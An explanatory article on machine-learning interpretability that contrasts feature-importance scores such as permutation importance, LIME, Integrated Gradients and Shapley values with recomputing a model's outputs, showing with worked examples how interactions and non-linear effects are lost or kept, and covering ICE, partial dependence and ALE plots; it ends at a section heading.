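# Recomputing a model's output versus scoring its features: what each shows about interactions and non-linear effects

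## What is a feature-importance score, and what does it mean to recompute the output?

A feature-importance score is a number that expresses how much one input to a machine-learning model matters to the model's output. Banks, hospitals and researchers use these scores to explain predictions from models too complex to understand by reading them, such as those with hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights. Another way to explain the same predictions is to recompute the output, which means changing the inputs and running the trained model again without retraining it.

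Both methods treat the model as a function, f, that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. Each input is a feature, such as a column in a table, a word in a sentence or a pixel in a picture. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction, such as why an applicant was refused, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

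### A loan model with four possible inputs

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The model has only two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady job and whether they have a guarantor. The figures are fictional, but they describe the model completely.

| Steady job | Guarantor | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
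| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 85% |

For an applicant who has both, we can measure how much the job contributed to the 85% by comparing them with an applicant without a job. A value that stands in for a missing feature is called a reference value, and in this table it is 0 for each feature. Choosing one is seldom this easy with real data, since nobody has an "absent" age or blood pressure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual substitutes: all zeros, the population average, draws from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred image. The survey concludes that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and the choice of reference introduces some of them.

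Now change one feature at a time. Starting from an applicant with neither, a job adds 10 points and a guarantor adds 5. These are the main effects, measured from this reference: the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. If the model were additive, meaning a plain sum of one-feature terms, an applicant with both would score 50 + 10 + 5 = 65. The model returns 85. The remaining 20 points appear only when job and guarantor occur together, and they are the interaction. Four runs of the model are enough to measure it:

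f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 85 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 20

The same sum also measures how much a guarantor changes the effect of a job. A job adds 30 points for someone with a guarantor and 10 points for someone without, a difference of 20. Comparing the effect of a guarantor with and without a job gives the same answer, 25 − 5. For an additive model, the four terms always cancel to zero. A negative result would mean that the features overlap, so having both adds less than the two separate gains combined.

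Non-linearity is different from interaction, and an additive model, which has no interactions, can still be strongly non-linear in each of its features. Add a third feature, income, and suppose that a rise from 20,000 to 40,000 increases the estimate by 15 points while a rise from 120,000 to 140,000 does not change it. The effect of income is then non-linear, because no single slope describes it. But if the curve is the same for every applicant, whatever their job or guarantor, income does not interact with either.

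### How the standard scores work

Impurity importance is a score for features in decision trees, which sort cases by a series of splits such as "steady job or not?". A group of past loans is impure if it mixes repaid and defaulted ones, and a useful split produces purer groups. *Interpreting Deep Forest through Feature Contribution and MDI Feature Importance* (2023) gives the decrease at a split as the group's impurity minus the size-weighted impurities of the two groups below it. Suppose 50 of 100 loans defaulted. On the Gini index, a common measure, the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on the job feature yields two groups of 50, with 10 and 40 defaults. Each has an impurity of 0.32, so the decrease is 0.18. The feature's score is the sum of these decreases over every split that uses it, each weighted by the share of the data that reaches the split, averaged over all the trees. Training already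 produces these numbers, so computing the score doesn't require running the model again. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that the score divides up the variance of the output if the features are independent and do not interact. Outside those conditions, Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined".

Permutation importance does rerun the model. One shuffles a single column of the table, so that each applicant receives another applicant's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the score as the average error with the column shuffled minus the average error without shuffling. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead uses the ratio of the two errors and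 calls it "model reliance". A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means it has no effect. Both scores are global, and computing them requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It divides the input into pieces that can be on or off, such as words of a text or patches of an image, then switches off random selections of them and runs the model on each altered version. It fits a linear formula to the outputs, using a limited number of features and giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The formula is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the complicated one near a single input, and its coefficients are the scores. With equal weights on all four runs of the loan model, the best-fitting surrogate is 45 + 20 for a job + 15 for a guarantor, which is off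 by 5 points in every row of the table. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is. In their tests, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with 5,000 altered inputs took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction of an image network took around ten minutes.

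Input gradients take much less computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) observed that the weights of a linear model show which pixels matter. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. A single backward pass computes all of them. Pixels with large derivatives are those where a small change would affect the output most. A current textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still defines saliency maps this way.

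A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output has risen by 1 since x = 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

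IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough to approximate the average.

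The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it as a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the d features, N is the set of all of them, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in a subset S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what feature i adds to a given subset, and the fraction weights each subset by how often it arises when the features join in random order. Two features can join in only two orders. A job adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the guarantor, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. The guarantor adds 5 if it comes first and 25 if it comes after the job, so its Shapley value is 15. Adding both values to the starting 50 gives 85, which is exactly the model's output.

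LIME's surrogate had the same 20 and 15 but began at 45 and ended at 80. Lundberg and Lee (2017) drew attention to this kind of discrepancy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a constant plus one score per feature, and that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the constant and the scores sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when its contribution grows. With a different weighting of the altered inputs, LIME's regression computes Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP and defined v(S) as the expected output given only the features in S.

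These conditions do not settle every disagreement between scoring methods. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer their own method on other grounds, but concede that choosing between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

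SHAP values are local, so the usual global score averages a feature's absolute SHAP value over every row in the dataset. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) ranks genes this way. The absolute value is essential because signed values can cancel out. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, so a signed average over the data would be zero for every feature, however influential. SAGE, a separate global score, applies Shapley's formula to the model's accuracy instead of its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, designed it to measure how much predictive power each feature supplies.

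### Many scores start from recomputed outputs

Scoring features and rerunning the model are mostly not rival techniques, because four of the six scores above use altered inputs. Permutation importance, LIME and the Shapley value run the model on altered inputs and condense the results. Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes at altered inputs instead of its outputs. Only impurity importance and the plain gradient use no altered inputs.

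In a second 2020 paper, *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee generalised this observation. They identified 26 existing methods that work by simulating the removal of features, and showed that three choices specify each one: how to remove a feature, which output to watch, and how to summarise the effect. The choices are independent, and they built more than 60 new methods by mixing them. A few familiar methods fit this pattern, as does occlusion, which blanks out part of an input, such as a patch of an image.

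| Score | Way of removing a feature | Output to watch | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set it to zero | One prediction | Change when one feature goes |
| Permutation importance | Draw a value from elsewhere in its column | Error over the dataset | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME (tables) | Draw a different value near or away from the original | One prediction | Coefficients of an additive surrogate |
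| SHAP | Average over draws from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Average over draws from the data | Error over the dataset | Shapley value |

In the loan model, the scores depend on the choice of summary even when the first two choices stay fixed. Leave-one-out starts with an applicant who has both features and removes each in turn, which gives 30 for the job and 25 for the guarantor. Adding each feature to an applicant with neither gives 10 and 5. The Shapley values are 20 and 15. All three pairs come from the same four outputs. Having both features raises the output by 35. The leave-one-out scores sum to 55 because they count the 20-point interaction twice, and the scores from adding features singly sum to 15 because they leave it out. The Shapley values sum to 35 because they count the interaction once, split equally between the two features.

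The main contrast in this subject is between keeping a model's outputs and keeping only a summary of them. Some authors call the summary "static" and the rerun "dynamic". You can compute every score in the last paragraph, and the interaction too, from the four outputs, but you can't recover the table from just the pair 20 and 15.

Covert and colleagues argue that a summary is still necessary because no reader could take in the output for every subset of features, even if a computer could produce them all. With d features there are 2^d subsets, which means 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Leave-one-out needs only one extra run per feature. Exact Shapley values generally require the outputs for all subsets, so software estimates them from a sample of subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a tree.

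Rerunning the model by hand avoids summarizing the outputs in a score, but the explanation still depends on which replacement value and which output a person chooses. Researchers disagree about whether replacement values should be drawn independently of the other features or be consistent with them, and this applies to both scores and reruns. The choice of output matters because an interaction in a predicted probability can disappear when the same model reports log-odds, a rescaling of probability that many classifiers use internally.

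### What the model does and what is true of the world

Readers of importance scores tend to confuse how the model uses a feature with what the feature indicates about the outcome being predicted. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to understand the bank's model, including its flaws, because that model made the decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug wants to learn about the disease rather than the particular model. Chen and colleagues argue that the two users need different versions of the Shapley value, one of which can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

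An example from Ewald and colleagues shows that a model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the target. Let a column X₁ contain random numbers with variance 1, let X₂ be an exact copy of it, and let the target Y be random numbers of the same kind, unrelated to either. The model predicts X₁ − X₂. On the original data this prediction is always zero, and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ stops the two columns from canceling, so the error rises to 3. Permutation importance for X₁ is therefore 2, a substantial score that correctly reflects the model's dependence on X₁, even though X₁ is unrelated to Y.

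It can also be a mistake to infer from a zero score that a feature is uninformative about Y. If Y equals X₁ and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁, a model can predict Y perfectly from X₁ alone. X₂ then scores zero, although X₂ alone would predict Y rather well. A feature may also be informative only in combination with another. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips comes up heads, and 0 otherwise, knowing one flip doesn't help predict Y, but the two together determine it.

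Fisher and colleagues point out that several models may predict almost equally well while depending on different features, so a variable that is important in one may be unimportant in another. Refining a single model's score cannot remove this difficulty, so they report a range, from the least to the most that any well-performing model in a chosen class relies on the feature. This range is more informative than one model's score for someone studying the world, but the other models are irrelevant to an applicant facing one particular bank.

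Rerunning a model with a changed feature is a real experiment, but only on the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. In the loan model, changing the guarantor entry from 0 to 1 for someone with a steady job raises the estimate by 25 points. Rerunning the model cannot establish whether finding a guarantor would make an applicant more likely to repay.

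## What is lost when a model's behaviour is reduced to one number per feature?

We can write any model as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair of features, and so on up to a single term for all of them together. Statisticians call this the functional decomposition, or functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The one-feature terms are the main effects, and all later terms are interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) computes the term for a set of features by holding those features at their actual values, averaging the model's output over the remaining features, and subtracting the terms for every smaller set within it, including the constant. If each missing feature is replaced by a single reference value,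 no averaging is needed.

For the loan applicant with both features, and a reference of 0, the terms are 50, 10, 5 and 20, which hold the same information as the four outputs. But their sizes depend on the reference. Suppose half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. If we average over these applicants instead of using 0, the constant becomes 62.5, the main effects become 10 and 7.5, and the interaction shrinks to 5. The model is the same, but the new reference already includes some applicants with both features, so part of the joint gain moves into the other terms.

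### Where each score puts the interactions

In the loan model, the three pairs of scores left the interaction out, split it or counted it twice. Fumagalli and colleagues classify many existing scores by which of these they do. One of their examples is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has one interaction between two features and another among all three. With every input at 1 and a reference of 0, the output is 5 and the scores are as follows.

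| Treatment of an interaction | Methods | Scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Adding one feature to the reference | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Split equally among its features | Shapley value, SHAP, SAGE | 1.83, 1.83, 1.33 | 5 |
| Given in full to each of its features | Leave-one-out, occlusion, permutation importance | 3, 3, 2 | 8 |

The Shapley value of x₁ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is its own term plus half of the two-way interaction and a third of the three-way one. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction between main, distributed and total effects in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They argue that none of these is the right way to allocate an interaction, because a model with interactions has no unique additive explanation.

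The sign of a feature's score can depend on how the method treats interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model rated its sentiment at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a baseline of 0.54. Added on its own, the word "but" lowers the rating. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out score are both positive, because "but" raises the rating in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable". Someone who sees only one of these scores cannot tell that another method would give the opposite sign.

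### Different models with identical scores

The simplest demonstration uses two yes-or-no inputs. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and the third function returns the average of the inputs. The rows below the outputs give explanations for the case where both inputs are 1, with a reference of 0.

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
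| Output at (1,0) or (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output if one input is removed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In AND, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the average, each contributes 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 0.5 in all three cases, so the scores don't show what the model would output without one of the inputs, although one extra run of the model would show this.

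These three functions belong to an infinite family. If each input has a main effect of m and the interaction is 1 − 2m, both Shapley values are 0.5 for every value of m. Different functions can share the same scores because a function of two binary inputs has four outputs, and three numbers (a constant and two scores) can't determine all four.

*Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, shows how having only one score per feature can mislead someone who uses the scores to decide what to change. It compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and average zero. At (1, 1, 1), both functions return 3 and give every feature a Shapley value of 1. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first output to 4 and the second to 5.

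A score of zero can be worse, because it can hide discrimination. In another of their examples, an invented admissions rule depends only on gender and department. It computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and it admits an applicant if the result is positive. A woman applying to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected. If both inputs average zero and are independent, her gender has a main effect of +1 and receives half of the −2 interaction, so its Shapley value is 0. The department's is also 0. Rerunning the rule with only her gender changed reveals the discrimination, since a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted.

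The same cancellation occurred in a small decision tree that Kumar and colleagues trained on real data to estimate from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. Its average estimate was 0.24. Fixing the light at 320 raised the average to 0.40, while fixing the hour at 10 left it at 0.25. With both fixed, the estimate was 0.01. Light therefore added 0.16 when the hour was unknown and subtracted 0.24 when the hour was known, which gives a Shapley value of −0.04. Someone reading that number would probably conclude that light hardly mattered.

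### Double counting in global scores

Global scores average over many rows, so they can lose more information than local ones. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare the product x₁x₂ with the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. The product has no main effects, because knowing one input leaves both outputs equally likely. Each feature's SHAP value is half the interaction, x₁x₂/2. In the average, the SHAP values are x₁/2 and x₂/2. All of these values are always 0.5 or −0.5, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 for every feature in both models, although only the product has an interaction.

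Flipping x₁ changes the product by 2, in a direction that depends on x₂, and changes the average by 1, always in the same direction as x₁. The local SHAP values preserve some of this difference, since among rows with x₁ = 1, x₁ has both positive and negative values for the product. Averaging the absolute SHAP values removes what remains of the difference.

Permutation importance distinguishes the two models, but adding its scores together counts the interaction twice. Suppose the true outcome is x₁x₂ and the model predicts it perfectly. After we shuffle x₁, half of the predictions are still right and the other half have the wrong sign. Each wrong prediction is off by 2, which gives a squared error of 4, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₂ has the same effect, so each feature scores 2. But shuffling both columns independently also raises the error to 2, not 4, because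 both scores measure the loss of the same interaction.

Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, observed this double counting in a simulation. Their outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁X₂ plus a little noise, with independent, normally distributed features. All four terms contributed equally to the variance. They trained four kinds of model on 10,000 rows and scored them on 500 test sets. For the models that had learned the interaction, permutation importance was about twice as high for X₁ and X₂ as for X₃, as expected if each feature receives full credit for the interaction as well as for its own term. When they divided the model's performance among the features using Shapley's formula, the ratio fell to about 1.5. A linear model without interactions gave all three features the same importance.

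SAGE, from Covert and colleagues, shares the credit in the same way. For the product x₁x₂, always predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 1. Knowing one input alone doesn't reduce this error, but knowing both reduces it to 0. SAGE credits each input with 0.5 of this improvement, so the scores sum to the model's actual predictive power. They still can't show that all of it came from an interaction, because the two inputs of (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which has no interaction, also score 0.5 each.

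Averages can hide differences between groups even when credit is shared among features. In a second simulation by Casalicchio and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on X₁ and only slightly on X₂ when a third feature, X₃, was 0, and the roles were reversed when X₃ was 1. Over all rows, X₁ and X₂ had almost equal permutation importance, about 77 each. Among rows with X₃ = 0, however, X₁ scored 152 and X₂ scored 1.4, while among rows with X₃ = 1, X₁ scored 1.3 and X₂ scored 151.

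### A curve reduced to a point

A single number also loses the shape of a feature's effect, even when the model has only one feature. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 1/3. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.25, so the SHAP value is 0.25 − 1/3, or about −0.083. Raising x to 0.6 increases the output to 0.36, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces the output to 0.16, so the negative score does not mean that a smaller x would raise the output.

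The score correctly compares the output with the average, but it doesn't show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output. At x = −0.5 the SHAP value is the same −0.083, and there increasing x lowers the output.

Other scores are no more informative about this function. Its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.26, the same as for the straight line 0.51x. A linear surrogate fitted over the whole interval with equal weights is flat, so x gets a score of zero although it completely determines the output. Tan and colleagues point out a similar problem with interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product x₁x₂ averages to zero at every value of x₁, so even a complete curve for each feature does not show the interaction.

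### Measuring the loss

Kumar and colleagues proposed attaching a warning, called a Shapley residual, to each Shapley value. Their method uses a diagram with a corner for each subset of features and an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature. Two features make a square and three make a cube. Each edge is labelled with the change in output from adding that feature. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, this change is the same along all of its edges.

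The residual for feature i comes from a least-squares fit. The target pattern keeps the changes on the feature's own edges and sets those on all other edges to zero. The fit finds values for the corners whose differences along the edges match this pattern most closely. The fitted difference between the full set and the empty set is the feature's Shapley value. The residual is the part of the pattern that the fit doesn't match, with one entry per edge. It is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every subset.

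With two features, the length of this residual is half the size of the interaction. The length is 10 points for each feature of the loan model, 0.5 for AND and for OR, and 0 for the average. It has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Residuals for groups of features can help locate an interaction. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, so they interact only with each other.

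The method requires the model's output for every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 or 30 of them. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

Another approach is to work out how accurate any set of scores could be. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) defines the deletion error for a subset of features as the gap between the actual fall in output when we remove the subset and the sum of its features' scores. If a model multiplies d yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1, removing any number of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. Every score would have to be 1 to predict the effect of removing one input correctly, but the scores would then predict a fall of 2 for removing two. With two inputs, no choice of scores brings the total error over all subsets below 1.

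You et al. calculated the lowest possible total error for 2 to 20 inputs and found that it grew roughly exponentially, a trend they conjecture continues. Their fitted curve reaches about 185,000 at 20 inputs, but this is a sum over more than a million subsets. The average error per subset is about 0.18, on an output that is either 0 or 1, compared with 0.25 for two inputs. The total grows because there are more subsets, and the scores don't become worse for a typical subset.

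The result also depends on the direction of the test. For a single product, if we start with no features and insert them, a score of zero for every input is right for all subsets except the full one, so the total error is at most 1. For a sum of two overlapping products, the lowest total insertion error appears to grow exponentially, though far more slowly, reaching about 200 at 20 inputs. Scoring groups of features instead of single ones removes the problem, provided the right groups are known. You et al. proved that a polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores for both kinds of error to be zero.

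Reducing a model's behaviour to one number per feature can discard a great deal or very little, depending on the data. Tan and colleagues trained neural networks on five datasets and fitted surrogates of increasing complexity to the networks' outputs. For hourly bike rentals, a sparse linear surrogate, with one weight per feature, had a typical error of 1.39 in predicting the actual rentals. Allowing a curve for each feature reduced this to 0.98, and adding interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.60. The network's own error was 0.38. On a set of credit applications, all of the surrogates except a decision tree were about as accurate as the network, and adding interactions between pairs made practically no difference.

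### What a single number is good for

Reporting the entire decomposition would lose nothing, but it has one term for every subset of features, which means 1,024 terms for ten features. Ten scores fit on a screen, and a reader can rank them because they are in the same units. Some indices report selected interactions alongside the scores, though computing one of them exactly still requires the model's output for every subset, as Kim and Lee (2026) note in *TT-FSI*.

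Each score measures a specific quantity exactly. Leave-one-out gives the effect of removing one feature from the full input, and the Shapley value divides a prediction among its features without a remainder. If the model is additive, the three treatments of interactions agree for a given reference, and each score is the feature's own term. One check for interactions that needs little computation is to compare what a feature adds to the reference with what its removal takes from the full input. A difference proves that the feature interacts with others, but agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

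Even for models with interactions, a sum of feature scores can approximate performance well. Covert and colleagues retrained a model on each of several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets, and compared its performance with the total SAGE score of the features in the subset. The correlation was above 0.95 for three datasets with few features (bank marketing, bike rentals and credit), 0.86 for a set of gene measurements, and only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Permutation importance, despite its double counting, had correlations within 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset, so sharing the credit correctly made little difference to this test.

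Short explanations also have an advantage with human readers, but they can hide non-linear effects. Tan and colleagues asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to answer questions about the bike-rental network, each using one type of explanation. Those who received a linear formula with two weights, one for the hour and one for the temperature, finished in about five minutes, faster than any other group. Most of them correctly calculated how the formula's prediction would change with the temperature. But all of them described demand as rising with the hour, and none noticed the peaks at rush hour.

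## How can an explanation keep the shape of a non-linear effect?

The linear formula that Tan and colleagues gave their readers could not show the rush-hour peaks because it described the hour with a single weight. A curve can show them, and we can draw one by repeating a one-at-a-time change. For one row of the data, such as a mild Tuesday at 3 p.m., we set the hour to each value from 0 to 23, keep every other feature as it was, and run the model each time. Plotted against the hour, the 24 outputs show how the model's output changes with the hour in that row.

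### One curve per row, and their average

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve and proposed drawing one for every row of the dataset. For row i, the curve is

ICEᵢ(z) = f(z, other features of row i)

where z runs over a grid of values for the chosen feature. The older partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves at each value of z:

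PD(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, other features of row i)

Both plots need the same runs of the model, which total 20,000 for 1,000 rows and a grid of 20 values. For the one-feature model f(x) = x², whose score at x = 0.5 did not show the effect's direction, each plot is the parabola.

With more features, the averaging can cancel an effect completely. This can happen with the earlier product x₁x₂ if x₁ is now spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often.

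| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve of a row with x₂ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| ICE curve of a row with x₂ = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the curves slope up and half slope down, all equally steeply, so their average is a flat line at zero. Someone who saw only that line would conclude that x₁ has no effect. Goldstein and colleagues produced the same pattern with a trained model. They generated 1,000 rows in which the outcome rose with one feature if another was positive and fell with it otherwise, then fitted boosted decision trees to them. The partial dependence plot was almost flat, while the ICE plot showed a clear cross.

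An ICE plot can also show that a feature does not interact with any other feature. In an additive model, the other features can only raise or lower a curve as a whole, so all the curves are parallel. A partial dependence plot can't show this, because many different sets of curves have the same average.

It is hard to see whether curves are parallel when they start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues added two variants. The centred plot subtracts each curve's value at one chosen point, usually the lowest value of the feature, so that the curves start from zero. The derivative plot draws the slope of each curve. The slopes coincide unless there is an interaction, and their standard deviation at each value of the feature indicates where the interaction is strongest.

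They applied both to a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged) that predicted house prices in districts of Boston. Partial dependence on the age of a district's homes was nearly flat, with at most a slight decline. The centred curves spread both upward and downward, and the gaps between them reached about 14% of the full range of prices. Their slopes were close to zero for districts with newer homes and diverged only for those with older homes.

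The spread shows that some feature interacts with age, but not which one. Colouring the curves by a second feature can help find it. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves by the number of rooms, most of the rising curves belonged to districts with larger homes and most of the falling ones to districts with smaller homes. This method tests only one candidate feature at a time, and the colours become hard to read if several features are involved.

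The difference between the average and the individual curves can matter a lot in practice. Goldstein and colleagues modelled a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment in the model barely changed the average predicted symptom score, but the change for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points, which is almost 20% of the range of scores in the data and clinically significant. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

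A flexible model can also fit noise, which can make the curves differ even when the data contain no interaction. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this with a test based on a police lineup. They fitted an additive model to the data, made 19 artificial datasets by adding its reshuffled errors back to its predictions, and trained the original kind of model on each. Any spread in these 19 plots must come from something other than a real interaction. A viewer guessing at random would have a 5% chance of picking the real plot out of the 20. The plot for the depression treatment was easy to pick out. In a dataset on white wine quality, the predicted rating varied with acidity by about 40% of the whole range, yet the real plot was easy to confuse with a fake one.

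### Accumulating small changes

Partial dependence combines every value of a feature with every row, including combinations that never occur in the data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that stays close to the real rows, called accumulated local effects (ALE). The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals.
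2. For each row, run the model twice, with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end of the row's own interval, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

As a formula, with zₖ₋₁ and zₖ as the ends of interval k:

ALE(x) = Σₖ average over rows i in interval k of [ f(zₖ, other features of row i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of row i) ] − constant

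The sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x. For f(x) = x² and four equal intervals between −1 and 1, the differences are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Starting from 0, the running total is −0.75, −1, −0.75 and 0, which is the parabola moved down by 1. With narrow intervals, centring the total gives x² − 1/3.

Averaging the model's output over the rows near each value of x gives what Apley calls a marginal plot, and Apley explains why it misleads. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is always nearly equal to x₁. Rows with a higher x₁ also have a higher x₂, so the average output rises by 2 for each unit of x₁. The differences in step 2 hold x₂ fixed within each row, so the ALE curve rises by 1, which is the effect of x₁ alone.

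ALE also takes much less computation than partial dependence. It runs the model twice per row however many intervals there are, so 1,000 rows take 2,000 runs instead of 20,000. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies ALE with each continuous feature divided into 20 intervals at quantiles of the data, so each interval holds roughly the same number of rows. Its model predicts how long patients or other subjects go without an event, and the vertical axis is the logarithm of their relative risk.

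But an ALE curve is still an average, and it is flat for the product x₁x₂ when the two features are independent. In every interval of x₁, the output rises for rows with x₂ = 1 and falls by the same amount for rows with x₂ = −1. ALE therefore avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but opposite effects can still cancel.

### SHAP values as points on a curve

Scores can also restore a curve if there are enough of them. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe the SHAP dependence plot, a scatter plot with one point per row. The horizontal axis is the feature's value and the vertical axis is its SHAP value. For f(x) = x², the SHAP value is x² − 1/3, so the points lie on the same parabola as the centred ALE curve. The score of −0.083 at x = 0.5 is one of these points, and it was uninformative because a single point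 doesn't show the curve's shape.

The plot also displays interactions, which partial dependence and ALE average away. When the SHAP calculation draws replacement values independently of the other features, an additive model gives all rows with the same feature value the same SHAP value, so the points form a thin line. Vertical spread then means that other features change this feature's contribution. For the product x₁x₂, the SHAP value of x₁ is half the interaction, so the points lie on two crossing lines with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. At x₁ = 0.8, half of the points are at 0.4 and half at −0.4. As with ICE curves, the spread doesn't show which other feature is involved, so people colour the points by a second feature to look for it.

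The slopes in the SHAP plot are half as steep as those of the ICE curves because the Shapley value splits an interaction equally among its features. Interactions among many features therefore cause less spread in a SHAP plot than in an ICE plot of the same model. However, the SHAP plot shows each row only at its actual value, so the reader can see where the data are dense or sparse.

### Splitting the data until the curves agree

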